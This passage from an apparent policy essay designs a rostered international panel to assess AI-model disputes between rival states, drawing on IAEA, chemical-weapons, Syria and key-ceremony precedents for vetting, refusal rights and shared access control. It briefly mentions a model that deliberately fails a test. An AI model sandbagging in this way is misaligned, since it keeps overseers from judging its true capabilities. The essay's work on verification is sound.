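The General Assembly endorsed the rules in 1990, and the only update since then was a 2007 revision of the technical appendices. In a *Joint Statement* (2025) on strengthening the Mechanism, issued in October 2025, Russia, China, Iran and 14 other states asked the Secretary-General to review the rules but did not propose specific amendments. The same states, joined by Algeria, repeated the request in October 2026, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

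China still takes part in the Mechanism. It has nominated experts and laboratories and led proficiency tests for laboratories in 2022 and 2024, 闫 reported in *中俄等18国发表联合声明* (2026) for the Chinese news site Huanqiu. This is mildly encouraging for an AI roster because it suggests that rival powers can put their people on the same list while they argue about the rules. But the Mechanism does not require them to let each other's nominees read their secrets.

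### Surrogate inspectors for the nuclear test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow inspectors to search for signs of a secret nuclear explosion and require them to reach the country within six days of a request. The treaty has not taken effect, so there are no real inspectors yet. The CTBTO, the organisation preparing for it, trains "surrogate inspectors" for exercises.

The CTBTO says its roster has about 170 inspectors. Some are its own staff, and the rest were nominated by states that have signed the test-ban treaty. Inspectors stay on the roster only if they remain physically fit, keep their skills up to date and still have their state's backing. The first two conditions would suit a roster of AI assessors, but the third is risky because a government could remove an assessor whose opinions it disliked.

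Surrogate inspectors also learn to negotiate. In one exercise described by the CTBTO, they had to agree with representatives of the inspected state on where to put their base and how to get supplies. AI assessors would need the same skill, for example if A's developer offered them a room in its offices and computers it had set up.

Full rehearsals are rare. The CTBTO (2026) planned a large field exercise in Namibia for 2026, its first since 2014. According to Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026*, the plan was for about 250 participants and 150 tonnes of equipment. A rehearsal for an AI panel would be far cheaper, since the assessors could practise on records from an old model in an ordinary secure office. It would also have to happen far more often, because an AI assessor who last practised in 2014 would never have tested a large language model. A nuclear inspector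 with the same gap would still know how rock responds to an explosion.

### The Syria investigation of 2013

In March 2013 Syria asked the UN to investigate an alleged chemical attack by rebels near Aleppo. Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, so the investigation fell to the Secretary-General, Ban Ki-moon, rather than the OPCW.

Ban chose the Swedish scientist Åke Sellström to lead a team of at least 15, according to VOA. The OPCW supplied scientists and equipment, and the World Health Organization supplied medical experts who could examine victims. Most of the team was to come from Nordic countries, Latin America or Asia. To avoid an appearance of bias, the UN planned to include nobody from the five permanent members of the Security Council, which had split over Syria. The team's job was to establish whether anyone had used chemical weapons, but not who.

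The UN had a team waiting in Cyprus within weeks because the OPCW and WHO already employed specialists who knew the work. This is better evidence for having permanent inspectors to borrow than for the roster. An AI body has no comparable organisation to borrow from. The nearest equivalents, AISI and CAISI, belong to governments.

The team then had to wait for permission to enter Syria. The government wanted the inspectors to visit only the site near Aleppo, while Ban insisted on looking at allegations against both sides. By late July the UN had received 13 reports of chemical attacks, according to The Moscow Times (2013). The inspectors reached Damascus on 18 August, nearly five months after Syria's request.

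Three days later a much larger attack hit Ghouta, on the outskirts of the capital. In a letter dated the same day, more than 35 states asked for a swift investigation, according to IPS's *U.S., UK, France Seek Wider U.N. Support for Syria Probe* (2013). The UN (2013) issued its report on Ghouta on 16 September, 26 days after the attack. The inspectors worked that fast partly because they were already in Damascus. According to the UN's *Secretary-General's remarks to the General Assembly on the Final Report* (2013), they returned to Syria from 25 to 29 September, and their final report of 13 December covered all the incidents that states had reported since March.

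The wait in Cyprus is the most useful lesson for an AI panel, because a roster can produce twelve vetted people in three days, but they will be idle if A has not agreed to open the test records. A and B should settle the terms of access when they set up the roster, before either knows whose model will be the first in dispute.

Leaving the great powers out of the team did not protect the Ghouta report from accusations of bias. Russia attacked it as slanted against the Syrian government and tainted by politics, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Will UN vote hold Syria accountable*. Russia supported Syria and blamed the rebels, so it might have objected whoever had written the report. But a Russian chemist on the team could have told Moscow whether the samples were sound, and Moscow would have found that judgment harder to dismiss.

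The UN lost little expertise through the exclusion, because many countries have good chemists. But with AI, if the organisers left out nationals of A and B, they would lose many of the people who know most about testing advanced models, as well as the only assessors each government is inclined to believe.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

The UN used an open application process to recruit members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. More than 2,600 people applied. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026 for three-year terms. They serve in a personal capacity, and no more than two may have the same nationality or affiliation. UN employees cannot join. Members must disclose any financial, professional or personal conflicts of interest.

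An open call can reach a scientist whose government would never nominate them, perhaps because they have criticised it. The UN's disclosure rule also covers experts who may have a stake in the outcome, a risk the Mechanism's rules largely overlook. But a disclosure form works only if people fill it in honestly, and someone working for an intelligence service would not disclose that.

The UN's scientific panel does not need security vetting because its members summarise existing research and their mandate excludes military uses of AI. The UN did not design the panel to handle secrets, so its members would need new background checks before receiving hazardous AI evidence. Appointing them also took nearly six months.

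The United States voted against the appointments, which passed by 117 votes to 2. A summary of published research can withstand one powerful government's opposition, but the twelve-person panel could not, because its finding has force only if both A and B accept it. Both governments would therefore need to agree on the selection procedure before either had a particular finding to fear.

### Problems an AI roster would inherit

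When only states can nominate, a government can choose only candidates who will not embarrass it. Vetting does little to prevent this, as the figures for B's nominees showed. For the six seats that belong to other states, the organisers could accept applications from individuals as well as nominations. For A's and B's seats, they could ask each government for more candidates than they need and keep those who do best on a skills test. Both governments would still control who took the test, but they could not fill the roster with loyal officials who knew nothing about AI.

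For candidates from poorer states, the obstacle is cost. Under the Mechanism's rules, states should equip their own experts but also lend equipment, so that experts aren't excluded from a team because their country lacks money. But UNODA relies on donations for most training, and in January 2026 it warned that funding for the year had become less predictable. AI assessors need computing power and access to the latest models, both of which are expensive. A network security specialist in Nairobi may understand an attack record well but never have used a model with its safeguards removed. Unless the body pays for that experience, most of its outsiders will come from rich countries, many of which are allies of A or B.

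B's intelligence service could also use the roster to identify the 60 people who might one day read A's secrets, and would have years to try to recruit them. Keeping the names unpublished would help, but nominees would still meet in training. If B had one nominee on a course the size of the one in Johannesburg, it would learn the names of the other 15 participants, and probably which of them drank too much or complained about money. To limit this, the body could train likely readers of the raw outputs separately from A's and B's nominees.

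### Choosing twelve assessors from sixty

Under the access plan, the panel has four groups of three: A's nationals, B's nationals, the readers of the raw outputs, and outsiders who see only the scores. Each group would benefit from one specialist in network attacks, one in testing AI models, and one in the computer logs that show who used the test machines. The pool of 60 could therefore have five people for each seat:

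| Skill | Nationals of A | Nationals of B | Outsiders cleared as readers | Outsiders cleared for scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network attacks | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Model testing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Computer logs | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The body would fill the roster and use it as follows:

1. **Test every candidate.** The UN checks its laboratories by having them analyse test samples. An AI body could give candidates records from old tests and ask whether the model had really succeeded.
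2. **Vet them in advance.** The joint board investigates the 15 possible readers, and the other 45 go through the lighter checks. The roster might need a year to become fully usable.
3. **Renew each place yearly.** Everyone updates their list of financial interests and foreign contacts and takes a new skills test on a recent model. The body drops anyone who fails or does not reply.
4. **Call the roster when a dispute begins.** People say whether they can come, and the body removes those with a conflict of interest, such as a former job at A's developer.
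5. **Draw one name for each seat by lot.** The body then draws reserves from the remaining names. Reserves stay available but see no evidence unless they replace someone.

The main drawback of moving faster is having to vet 15 possible readers instead of three. Twelve of those investigations will be unnecessary for the first dispute but may be needed for the second.

Reserves matter because people on a roster can decline to serve. Robert Kelley, the weapon engineer who inspected Iraq for the IAEA, told Reuters in 2013 that he would not volunteer for Syria and that any Westerner who did "should see it as a suicide mission". Reading records in an office is much safer, but jobs and families may still keep assessors from serving. Suppose each person on the AI roster has a 60% chance of being available and free of conflicts, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of the five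 candidates for a given seat can serve is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. The chance of filling all twelve seats is about 88%. If each person's chance rose to 80%, the body could fill every seat more than 99% of the time. To improve availability, it could pay people a retainer to keep certain months free.

### What the lot protects against

A lottery takes the final choice away from the body's director, whom one of the rivals would otherwise accuse of favouritism. It also makes secretly recruiting a reader less useful. If B has recruited one of the 15 possible readers, and everyone is available, that person has a one-in-five chance of being drawn. B would need a recruit in each of the three skill groups to have about a 49% chance (1 − 0.8³) of getting at least one onto the panel, and each recruit would have to get through the yearly renewals without being caught.

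B's recruit would have one advantage because they would always be available. If each of the other four candidates for the seat has a 60% chance of being able to serve, the recruit's chance of being drawn rises from 20% to about 33%. This is another reason to pay the retainer.

Both governments would have to trust the draw. A, B and the international body could each write down a number from 1 to 5 and hand it over in a sealed envelope before anyone opens one. An official then opens all three in front of witnesses, adds the numbers and divides by five. The remainder gives the chosen candidate's place on the list, with zero meaning fifth. For example, 4, 3 and 5 add up to 12, which leaves a remainder of 2, so the second person on the list would serve. As long as one of the three parties chooses its number at random and keeps it secret, every candidate has an equal chance, even if the other two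 work together.

Choosing by lot cannot make B's nationals independent, because B's government proposed all 15 of them. A random draw could also put two or three readers from the same country on one panel, so the body should redraw whenever two readers share a nationality.

The body should also settle any objections to particular people before the draw. If B could reject names afterwards without limit, it could keep rejecting them until its own recruit was drawn.

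## Letting states refuse named assessors

A treaty can let a government turn down a candidate it cannot vet. Arms control organisations do this through designation, in which the organisation proposes a named inspector to a state and the state accepts or refuses. Refusal is an easy substitute for shared vetting. It also protects informants, because the state usually doesn't have to say what it knows. But a state with something to hide can also refuse the people most likely to find it.

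### The rules on designation

The IAEA's agreements with most states that have no nuclear weapons follow a model called INFCIRC/153. Under paragraph 85, the Director General sends the state each proposed inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade, and the state has 30 days to answer. The Director General may designate only officials whom the state has accepted, so silence does not count as consent.

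Paragraph 9, in the copy kept online by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), also lets the state object at any later time without giving a reason. The agency must then propose someone else. If repeated refusals would impede inspections, the Director General can refer the matter to the Board of Governors, the member states that oversee the agency, for "appropriate action". The model does not specify how many refusals are too many or what the Board should do.

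The Additional Protocol, a 1997 model for a supplementary agreement, simplifies the procedure. After the agency notifies the state that the Board has approved an inspector, the designation takes effect unless the state rejects that person within three months. The agency no longer has to chase replies, although the state has longer to object. The Protocol also gives the state one month to issue a visa. Under INFCIRC/153, the state need only issue visas "as quickly as possible", so it can formally accept an inspector and still keep them out by delaying the visa.

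The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* gives states less freedom to refuse inspectors. A state has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list and need not give reasons. If it does not respond, it is taken to have accepted them. It can later object to an inspector it has already accepted, but the objection takes effect only after 30 days. Once the organisation has announced an inspection, the state cannot remove anyone from the team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council, a committee of member states.

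For challenge inspections, the organisation draws the team from a special list that states have already had the chance to object to. According to FAS's *Part X. Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the team may not include nationals of the accusing or the accused state. This rule would remove six members of the twelve-person panel.

The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers added a condition about nationality. Iran agreed to raise the number of designated inspectors to between 130 and 150 within nine months, and to generally accept inspectors from countries with which it had diplomatic relations. This left it free to refuse all Americans. A nationality rule lets a state refuse inspectors without accusing any individual of spying, but it excludes good inspectors along with bad ones.

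In Resolution 1441, adopted in November 2002, the UN Security Council gave Iraq no say in the choice of inspectors. The Council left that choice to UNMOVIC and the IAEA and required them to use the most qualified and experienced experts available. The heads of the two organisations had to report any Iraqi interference to the Council immediately.

| | Time to refuse a proposed inspector | If the state does not answer | Reasons needed | Later objections | After repeated refusals |
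|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/153 | 30 days | No designation | No | At any time | Referral to the IAEA's Board |
| Additional Protocol | 3 months | Inspector accepted | No | At any time | Referral to the IAEA's Board |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 30 days | Inspector accepted | No | After 30 days' notice, but not against an announced team | Referral to the Executive Council |
| 2015 Iran deal | 3 months, under the Additional Protocol | Inspector accepted | No | At any time | Referral to the IAEA's Board |
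| Resolution 1441 | No right to refuse | Does not apply | Does not apply | None | Interference reported to the Security Council |

### Iran's refusals in 2023

Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in February 2021, which left it under the older rules. *The Text of the Agreement Between Iran and the Agency* (IAEA, 1974) closely follows the wording of the model agreement and lets Iran object to an inspector at any time.

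On 16 September 2023 Iran withdrew the designation of several IAEA inspectors, having recently removed another. In *IAEA Director General's Statement on Verification in Iran*, Rafael Grossi (2023) conceded that Iran's agreement with the agency formally permitted this, but he called it "disproportionate and unprecedented" because it removed about a third of the core group of the agency's most experienced inspectors for Iran. Those removed were experts in uranium enrichment, the part of Iran's programme that worried other governments most.

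The agency did not publish a number, but a diplomatic source told AFP that Iran had barred eight inspectors, including French and German nationals (SpaceWar, *IAEA decries Iran's inspector exclusion as 'unjustified'*, 2023). If that is right, the core group had about 24 members and Iran barred a third of them. Eight is only about 6% of the 130 to 150 inspectors foreseen in the 2015 deal, so a rule based only on the number of inspectors would have missed most of the damage.

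Mohammad Eslami, the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation, gave two explanations for refusing the inspectors. He said that they came from three European countries that had shown "harsh political behaviors" (IAEA, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2023), and that the inspectors themselves had "politically oriented agendas" (Davenport, *IAEA Condemns Iran for Failure to Cooperate*, 2023). The first explanation would apply to any French or German inspector, however impartial. Grossi objected that this reasoning made the agency's technical work depend on what other governments said about Iran.

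On 31 October Grossi, the agency's head, wrote to Eslami that the withdrawals risked impeding inspections, the agreement's test for referring refusals to the Board. Eslami replied that Iran was within its rights and that the warning "lacks any legal basis", but said he was looking for ways to meet Grossi's request to reinstate the inspectors. The Board took no action against Iran at its November meeting. The procedure for repeated refusals therefore put little pressure on Iran, even though Grossi had called the harm direct and serious.

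Iran could also keep people out by refusing them visas. In 2023, a group of governments complained that Iran had denied visas to agency officials, according to the Danish Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement*.

### The 2025 law and the spying accusations

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board declared Iran in violation of its obligations. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day, and the United States joined in before the fighting ended on 24 June. In Iran's parliament, 221 of the 223 members present then voted to suspend cooperation with the agency, according to JURIST's *Iran president signs law suspending cooperation with International Atomic Energy Agency*. President Masoud Pezeshkian signed the law on 2 July. Iran had previously refused particular inspectors. After the signing, every inspection needed the approval of its Supreme National Security Council, whoever the inspectors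 were, according to The Irish Times' *Iran committed to Non-Proliferation Treaty, says foreign minister* (2025).

Accusations of spying accompanied the law. Mahmoud Nabavian, deputy chairman of the parliament's national security committee, said body checks kept finding microchips in inspectors' shoes. Iran International's *UN nuclear inspectors hid microchips in their shoes, Iranian MP alleges* (2025) also quotes him accusing the agency of passing secrets to foreign governments, and Grossi of giving Iranian data to Western states. The hardline newspaper Kayhan accused Grossi of spying for Mossad, Israel's intelligence service, and called for his arrest and execution.

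No public evidence supports the microchip story. Nabavian named no inspector, and Iran International's account mentions no photograph or test of a chip. If searches had found chips every time, Iran would have had a much stronger reason to remove inspectors in 2023 than the behaviour of European governments. Nabavian also asked how the outside world had learned about Natanz, Iran's main enrichment site. An Iranian opposition group revealed it publicly in August 2002, about six months before IAEA inspectors first went there.

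His complaint about data is better supported. Iran's agreement forbids the agency to share what it learns with any state, except for information that the Board needs. The Board's members include governments hostile to Iran, which can therefore receive Iranian data legally. Journalists see some of it too, since AFP based part of its November 2023 story on two confidential agency reports. This shows that confidential material reaches outsiders, but not that an inspector passed it to them or that Israel used it to choose targets. UNSCOM's history in Iraq makes spying by inspectors plausible in general, but it does not prove that inspectors in Iran have done so.

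Iran's grievance was also political. An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, called the agency's failure to condemn the attacks "the final straw". According to the analyst, many in Tehran had stopped seeing the agency as a technical referee. Better vetting of inspectors would have done little to change that view.

### The position in late 2026

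Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on 9 September 2025 on a way to resume inspections. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran on 28 September, and Iran said it would suspend the arrangement (Davenport 2025, *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions Return*). Iran formally cancelled it that November, after the IAEA Board passed a resolution urging full cooperation (Davenport 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*). Some inspections continued at sites that had not been bombed, including the Tehran Research Reactor.

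A new war began on 28 February 2026. In June, Grossi said that an interim deal between the United States and Iran would let inspectors visit the enrichment sites, but an Iranian diplomat insisted that visits would have to wait for a final deal (Yamaguchi and Gambrell, 2026, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating in public*).

By November the agency had still not returned to the sites bombed in June 2025. At a Board meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*). Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran confused the victim with the aggressor, according to the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV (2026, *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats*). Iran had already told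 the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while Iran faced military threats.

EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that the IAEA's only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. It reports that Iran also cited an American offer of a reward for nuclear information. The reward is a more concrete worry than microchips because it could tempt an inspector whom no intelligence service had approached.

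Limits on Iran's right to refuse individual inspectors might have kept the enrichment experts in place in 2023. Such limits could not have restored access to the bombed sites, because after the bombing Iran was refusing the inspections themselves.

### Free refusal and no refusal

If Government A could refuse assessors freely, it would have the same opportunity as Iran. It could accept most of the pool and reject the few people best able to tell whether a model had deliberately failed a test. If two rivals can each refuse assessors freely, the panel may never form. Both draft AI treaties discussed earlier come close to this arrangement, because the inspected state and the state that requested the inspection must both approve the team.

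Suppose A and B each refuse half of the 15 possible readers of the raw outputs, independently of each other. About four readers would remain. If the 15 are split evenly into three skill groups, each group would have a 0.75⁵, or about 24%, chance of losing all five of its readers. The chance that at least one group would be empty is about 56%.

Resolution 1441 avoided this problem, but Iraq never had to agree that the inspectors were impartial. Iraq let them in under threat of invasion, and in January 2003 Saddam Hussein accused them of doing intelligence work. Nobody could credibly threaten A or B with invasion. If A had no say in who read its records, it could dismiss an unwelcome finding by saying it had never trusted the assessors.

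If a state has a limited veto over assessors and chooses not to refuse one, it will find it harder to call that assessor a spy after losing the case.

### Three ways to limit refusals

Each rival could refuse a fixed number of candidates without giving reasons. This suits a government whose secret source has identified a rival's recruit, but it is much less useful to a government that is guessing. If one of the five readers in a skill group is state B's recruit and state A does not know which, a single refusal has only a one-in-five chance of removing the recruit.

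The limit should apply to the number of people a state is refusing at any one time, not to refusals per year. If state A could refuse one person a year, it could remove three readers in three years, and the joint board might need up to a year to vet each replacement. If A could refuse only one person at a time, it would have to readmit the first before refusing a second.

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can't have inspectors removed from a team once the organisation has announced an inspection. An AI body should end the right to refuse earlier, before a case opens, because a developer may know for months that its next model will cause a dispute, and A could remove awkward readers in the meantime. States could object only during one month a year, when everyone on the roster renews their place. A and B would not know which of them would be inspected next, so each would have some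 reason to keep good readers on the list. But a reader may take a bribe the week after the list closes. New evidence of corruption therefore needs a separate procedure, or A would have to show its secrets to someone it knew to be corrupt.

**Reasons heard by a neutral board.** A state could refuse any number of candidates if it persuaded a neutral board that each objection was sound. The disputes clause in Iran's agreement with the IAEA is a possible model. Each side names an arbitrator, and those two choose a third. If a side fails to name one within 30 days, or the two cannot agree on the third within another 30, either side can ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointment. A decision requires the agreement of two of the three arbitrators and binds both sides.

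This clause would probably not have kept the inspectors in their posts in 2023, because Iran had the right to refuse them without giving a reason. A board needs a list of acceptable grounds for refusal. These might include a financial interest, a past breach of secrecy or evidence of work for an intelligence service. Nationality, statements by the candidate's government and earlier findings that the refusing state disliked should not count. Eslami's complaint about three European countries would not have been an acceptable ground.

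An AI dispute also leaves no time to appoint arbitrators from scratch, which could take two months. A and B should choose them when they set up the roster and give them perhaps two weeks to rule on an urgent objection. The reader would see no raw outputs until they ruled. A board could still do little with evidence that A refused to show it, so a state whose objection relied on a secret source would need to use its free refusal.

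### How many refusals the pool can bear

The pool of 60 could withstand 48 refusals, four for each seat, if everyone in it is available and the refusals are spread evenly. If a state aims all its refusals at one skill group, the pool fails after five. Iran removed about a third of a core group of inspectors, and the same proportion of the 15 readers would be about five.

The limit falls further because some people may not be free to serve. The table keeps the earlier assumption that each person has a 60% chance of being available, and also assumes that all refusals fall on the same group of readers.

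| Refusals in one group | Readers left in that group | Chance of filling that seat | Chance of filling all three readers' seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 99% | 97% |
| 1 | 4 | 97% | 95% |
| 2 | 3 | 94% | 92% |
| 3 | 2 | 84% | 82% |
| 4 | 1 | 60% | 59% |
| 5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The panel can therefore allow A and B one refusal each, even if both use it on the same group. With two each, the panel would have only a 59% chance of getting all three readers in the worst case. A retainer that raised availability to 80% would raise this chance to 80% as well, but one group would still depend on a single person, who could fall ill.

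The lottery makes refusing the best reader less tempting. If all five people in a group are available, there is a four-in-five chance that A would use its refusal on someone who was not going to serve. This works only if the other four are nearly as good, which is another reason to test skills yearly.

A and B could have more freedom to refuse each other's nationals, who never see the raw outputs. If A refuses one of B's network specialists, B can nominate another, and the lighter checks on the replacement might take a month or two. A state should not be able to empty a group by refusing its members, so the body could require at least three people to remain in each.

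The best arrangement for the readers is probably to give each rival one standing refusal that needs no reasons, and to have the neutral board decide every other objection. If A still rejects a reader after losing before the board, the body should keep that person on the panel rather than send the case back to a committee of governments, as the IAEA's rules do. A could then withhold its records, but it would have to do so openly, and the panel could report that it had done so after a fair hearing.

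## Mixed-nationality teams and shared control of access

Even with a well-kept roster and a joint board, one or two of the twelve assessors may be working for somebody else. The panel can plan for this by arranging the work so that no single person or state can copy the evidence, alter it or block access to it, rather than by looking for twelve people who are certain to be honest. However, a rule requiring more people to open a file also makes it easier to obstruct access, even as it makes theft harder.

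### The two-person rule

Under a two-person rule, nobody may be alone with sensitive material. Two authorised people enter the room together, watch each other and leave together. The second person must understand the work well enough to notice something wrong, since a diplomat watching a network specialist type commands might not realise that the specialist was copying a file.

Suppose two of the twelve assessors are disloyal. An assessor chosen at random to work alone would be disloyal one time in six. Both members of a random pair would be disloyal only one time in 66, because twelve people can form 66 different pairs. This protection weakens over many sessions. If the panel drew a new random pair for each of 30 sessions, the two disloyal assessors would have about a 37% chance of working together at least once. If it randomly divided the twelve into six permanent pairs, the chance would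 be one in 11, but two disloyal partners would then work together in all their sessions.

Pairing staff across the rival states works better than drawing pairs at random. If all three of B's nationals report to B, three of the 66 possible pairs would be made up entirely of people working for B. The panel can rule these out by always pairing a national of B with a national of A, who would want to catch the other stealing. The remaining danger is that B has secretly recruited one of A's nationals.

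Under the access plan, nationals of the rivals A and B do not read the raw outputs, but they can still guard them. One national of each could unlock the room together and sit where they can see the readers' hands but not their screens. At least two of the three readers would work side by side. To smuggle out a copy, a reader would have to get it past another reader and two guards who distrust each other.

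The two-person rule is harder to apply than it sounds. The US National Security Agency (NSA) adopted it for its data centres after Edward Snowden, a contractor, took about 1.5 million documents, as estimated by the Department of Defense Inspector General. In August 2016 the Inspector General found that the NSA had only partly implemented the rule. Auditors saw unlocked server racks at three of the four sites they visited. A year earlier, the NSA had told Congress that it had completed 34 of its 40 new security measures. In 2019 the NSA's own watchdog was still finding data centres and equipment rooms without proper two-person controls, according to Defense One (2019).

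A panel with one reading room has a much easier job than the NSA. But Snowden was a systems administrator, so the panel should apply the rule to the technicians who maintain its computers as well as to the assessors.

### Splitting a key

Quorum access extends the two-person rule to a larger group, requiring a set number of members to act together before anyone can open the evidence. The panel can enforce it by encrypting the evidence and dividing the key through secret sharing, which gives each keyholder a number, called a share, that is useless alone.

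For example, suppose the key is 7. The organiser picks another number at random, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3*x*. At *x* = 1, 2 and 3, the line has the values 10, 13 and 16. The organiser gives each of three keyholders one of these values and its *x*, and destroys the original numbers, 7 and 3.

Any two keyholders can now recover the key:

- **First and second:** the line rises from 10 to 13 in one step, so it rises by 3 per step. One step back from 10 is 7.
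- **First and third:** the line rises from 10 to 16 in two steps, again 3 per step. One step back from 10 is 7.
- **Second and third:** the line rises from 13 to 16 in one step. Two steps back from 13 is 7.

A single keyholder cannot work out the key. Many lines have the value 10 at position 1, including one that starts at 2 and rises by 8 at each step, so someone who knows only that point cannot tell which line is the right one. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like the hours on a clock, so every possible key remains equally likely. To require three people, the organiser uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

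The organiser still knows the key, and so does anyone who puts the shares back together. Keyholders can avoid the first problem by generating the key jointly, so that nobody ever holds all of it. They can also use threshold encryption, in which each keyholder contributes a partial decryption without handing over a share. Any *t* of *K* parties can then decrypt a message, which stays secret from anyone with fewer than *t* of the contributions (Cini, Lai and Woo, research notice, International Association for Cryptologic Research, 2025).

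### Sixteen years of an international quorum

An international quorum has helped to control the root key for the internet's address system since 2010. When a computer looks up a website's address, it can check that the answer is genuine by following a chain of digital signatures that begins with this single key. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the outsiders involved. Seven officers serve each of two secure sites, and another seven people hold the means of recovering a backup. One of the seven backup holders is Chinese and has served since 2010, alongside two Americans. A Russian was an officer from 2010 to 2023.

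These keyholders are volunteers. According to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*, they must pass a background check and may not belong to the organisations that manage the root. IANA can retire officers after five years, but it replaces no more than one at each regular ceremony, so most of the group always knows the procedure.

One keyholder describes the signing ceremony in APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025). The keyholders check seals and serial numbers and unlock the boxes, while staff follow a script to do the signing. The organisers log everyone who enters or leaves and broadcast the ceremony live. A failed safe lock once caused a two-day delay. IANA publishes recordings and audit material afterwards, as it did for *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026), held in California in August.

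The key ceremonies are good evidence that people from rival countries can share control of something important for a long time. They are weaker evidence that this would work in an AI dispute, because the keyholders don't represent governments, no government gains much by stopping a ceremony, and the keyholders never see the secret they protect. The ceremonies are also broadcast, which an AI panel's sessions could not be.

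Both sites are also in the United States. The keyholder who wrote the APNIC article worries that government action could keep foreign colleagues out, and suggests considering sites near offices in Geneva or Singapore. If an AI panel kept its only vault in state A, that state could prevent a quorum by refusing a visa to the keyholder from state B.

### How many keys to require

The panel has to choose how many keyholders must agree. Suppose it has five who act independently, each with a 90% chance of cooperating when asked and, separately, a 5% chance of being corrupt.

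| Keyholders required | Chance the evidence opens when needed | Refusals that keep it shut | Chance that corrupt keyholders could open it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | More than 99.9% | 4 | 1 in 44 |
| 3 of 5 | 99% | 3 | 1 in 860 |
| 4 of 5 | 92% | 2 | 1 in 33,000 |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | 1 | 1 in 3.2 million |

One person who is ill, loses a key or is ordered to refuse can block access if all five are required, even though that rule looks safest. In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), whose members study these methods, held an online election in which three trustees each held part of the key to the result, and all three parts were needed. Schneier reports in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* that one trustee, Moti Yung, lost his part and the association had to annul the election. The association called it an "honest but unfortunate" mistake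 in an announcement reproduced in *When your security is too secure*. It then reran the election with a rule that any two of the three parts were enough. If each trustee had a 90% chance of still having a working key, that change would have raised the chance of getting a result from 73% to 97%.

The table's 99% also assumes that the keyholders act independently, which a government can prevent simply by ordering its national to refuse. Suppose the five keyholders are one national of A, one of B and three people from other states. If A orders its keyholder to refuse, the chance of opening the evidence under a three-of-five rule falls to about 95%. If A also persuades the government of one of the three outsiders to order a refusal, the chance falls to 73%, and a third refusal would make opening the evidence impossible.

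If *n* people hold keys and *t* must agree, a bloc of *t* can open the evidence alone, and a bloc of *n* − *t* + 1 can block access. Suppose all twelve assessors held keys. The panel would have to require at least four keys to stop B's three nationals from opening the evidence alone, and no more than nine to stop them from blocking access. If B could also count on two of the outsiders, only a requirement of six or seven keys would prevent both. Once a bloc holds six of the twelve keys, no requirement prevents both, because the bloc can open the evidence if six or fewer keys are required and block access if seven or more are.

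A would probably still demand a veto, because the evidence belongs to it. The panel could let A veto copying but not reading. Any three of the five keyholders could open a record inside the room, but all five would have to agree before a copy went to anyone outside. Encryption can enforce the first rule, but the second depends on guards and locks, because software can't stop someone from photographing a record once it is on a screen.

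### Reading rooms and logs

In a supervised reading room, assessors leave their phones outside and read on terminals with no network connection and no place to plug in a drive. Their notes stay in the room. Somebody has to supply the terminals, and after UNSCOM's hidden antennas, neither rival should take the other's word about them. Baker and colleagues suggest "mutually vetted" devices for monitoring AI chips, and the panel could treat its terminals the same way. A and B could agree on a batch of ten, choose one at random for the room and take the other nine apart.

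A log would record who entered, when, and which files they opened. If each entry includes a digital fingerprint of the one before it, changing an old entry makes every later fingerprint wrong. A, B and the international body would each keep a copy and could compare them at any time. A and B could see names and times immediately but file numbers only after the finding, because a list of opened files would show A what the readers suspected.

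Adding guards does not always make such a room safer. Scott Sagan, an American political scientist, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that adding security forces at nuclear sites may reduce security, because one fault may defeat several safeguards at once, guards may leave the work to each other, and people who feel protected may take more risks. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a simple security system and found support for two of these three effects, including the shared fault. A simulation can show that these effects are possible but not how common they are. Even a team of guards from four countries would be exposed to a shared fault if they all relied on the same door alarm.

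None of these measures stops a reader from remembering what they read. Shared control protects model weights and complete records well, because nobody can memorise weights and few people could memorise a record of several thousand commands. But it does very little to protect a short, new idea, and the idea that makes an attack work may fit in one sentence. To protect such an idea, the panel still depends on having only three readers.

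### Neighbours who inspect each other

Argentina and Brazil, which had both run nuclear programmes outside full international inspection, created the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) in 1991 to check each other's nuclear activities. Under the agency's rule of crossed inspections, inspectors from each country inspect plants in the other.

The inspectors first go to ABACC for a briefing and to collect their equipment and seals. The plant's operator accompanies them on the visit. Afterwards the inspectors write a report, return the equipment and enter their results in a database. ABACC compares these results with each country's accounts of its nuclear material, and a serious discrepancy can lead to a special inspection, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear threats.

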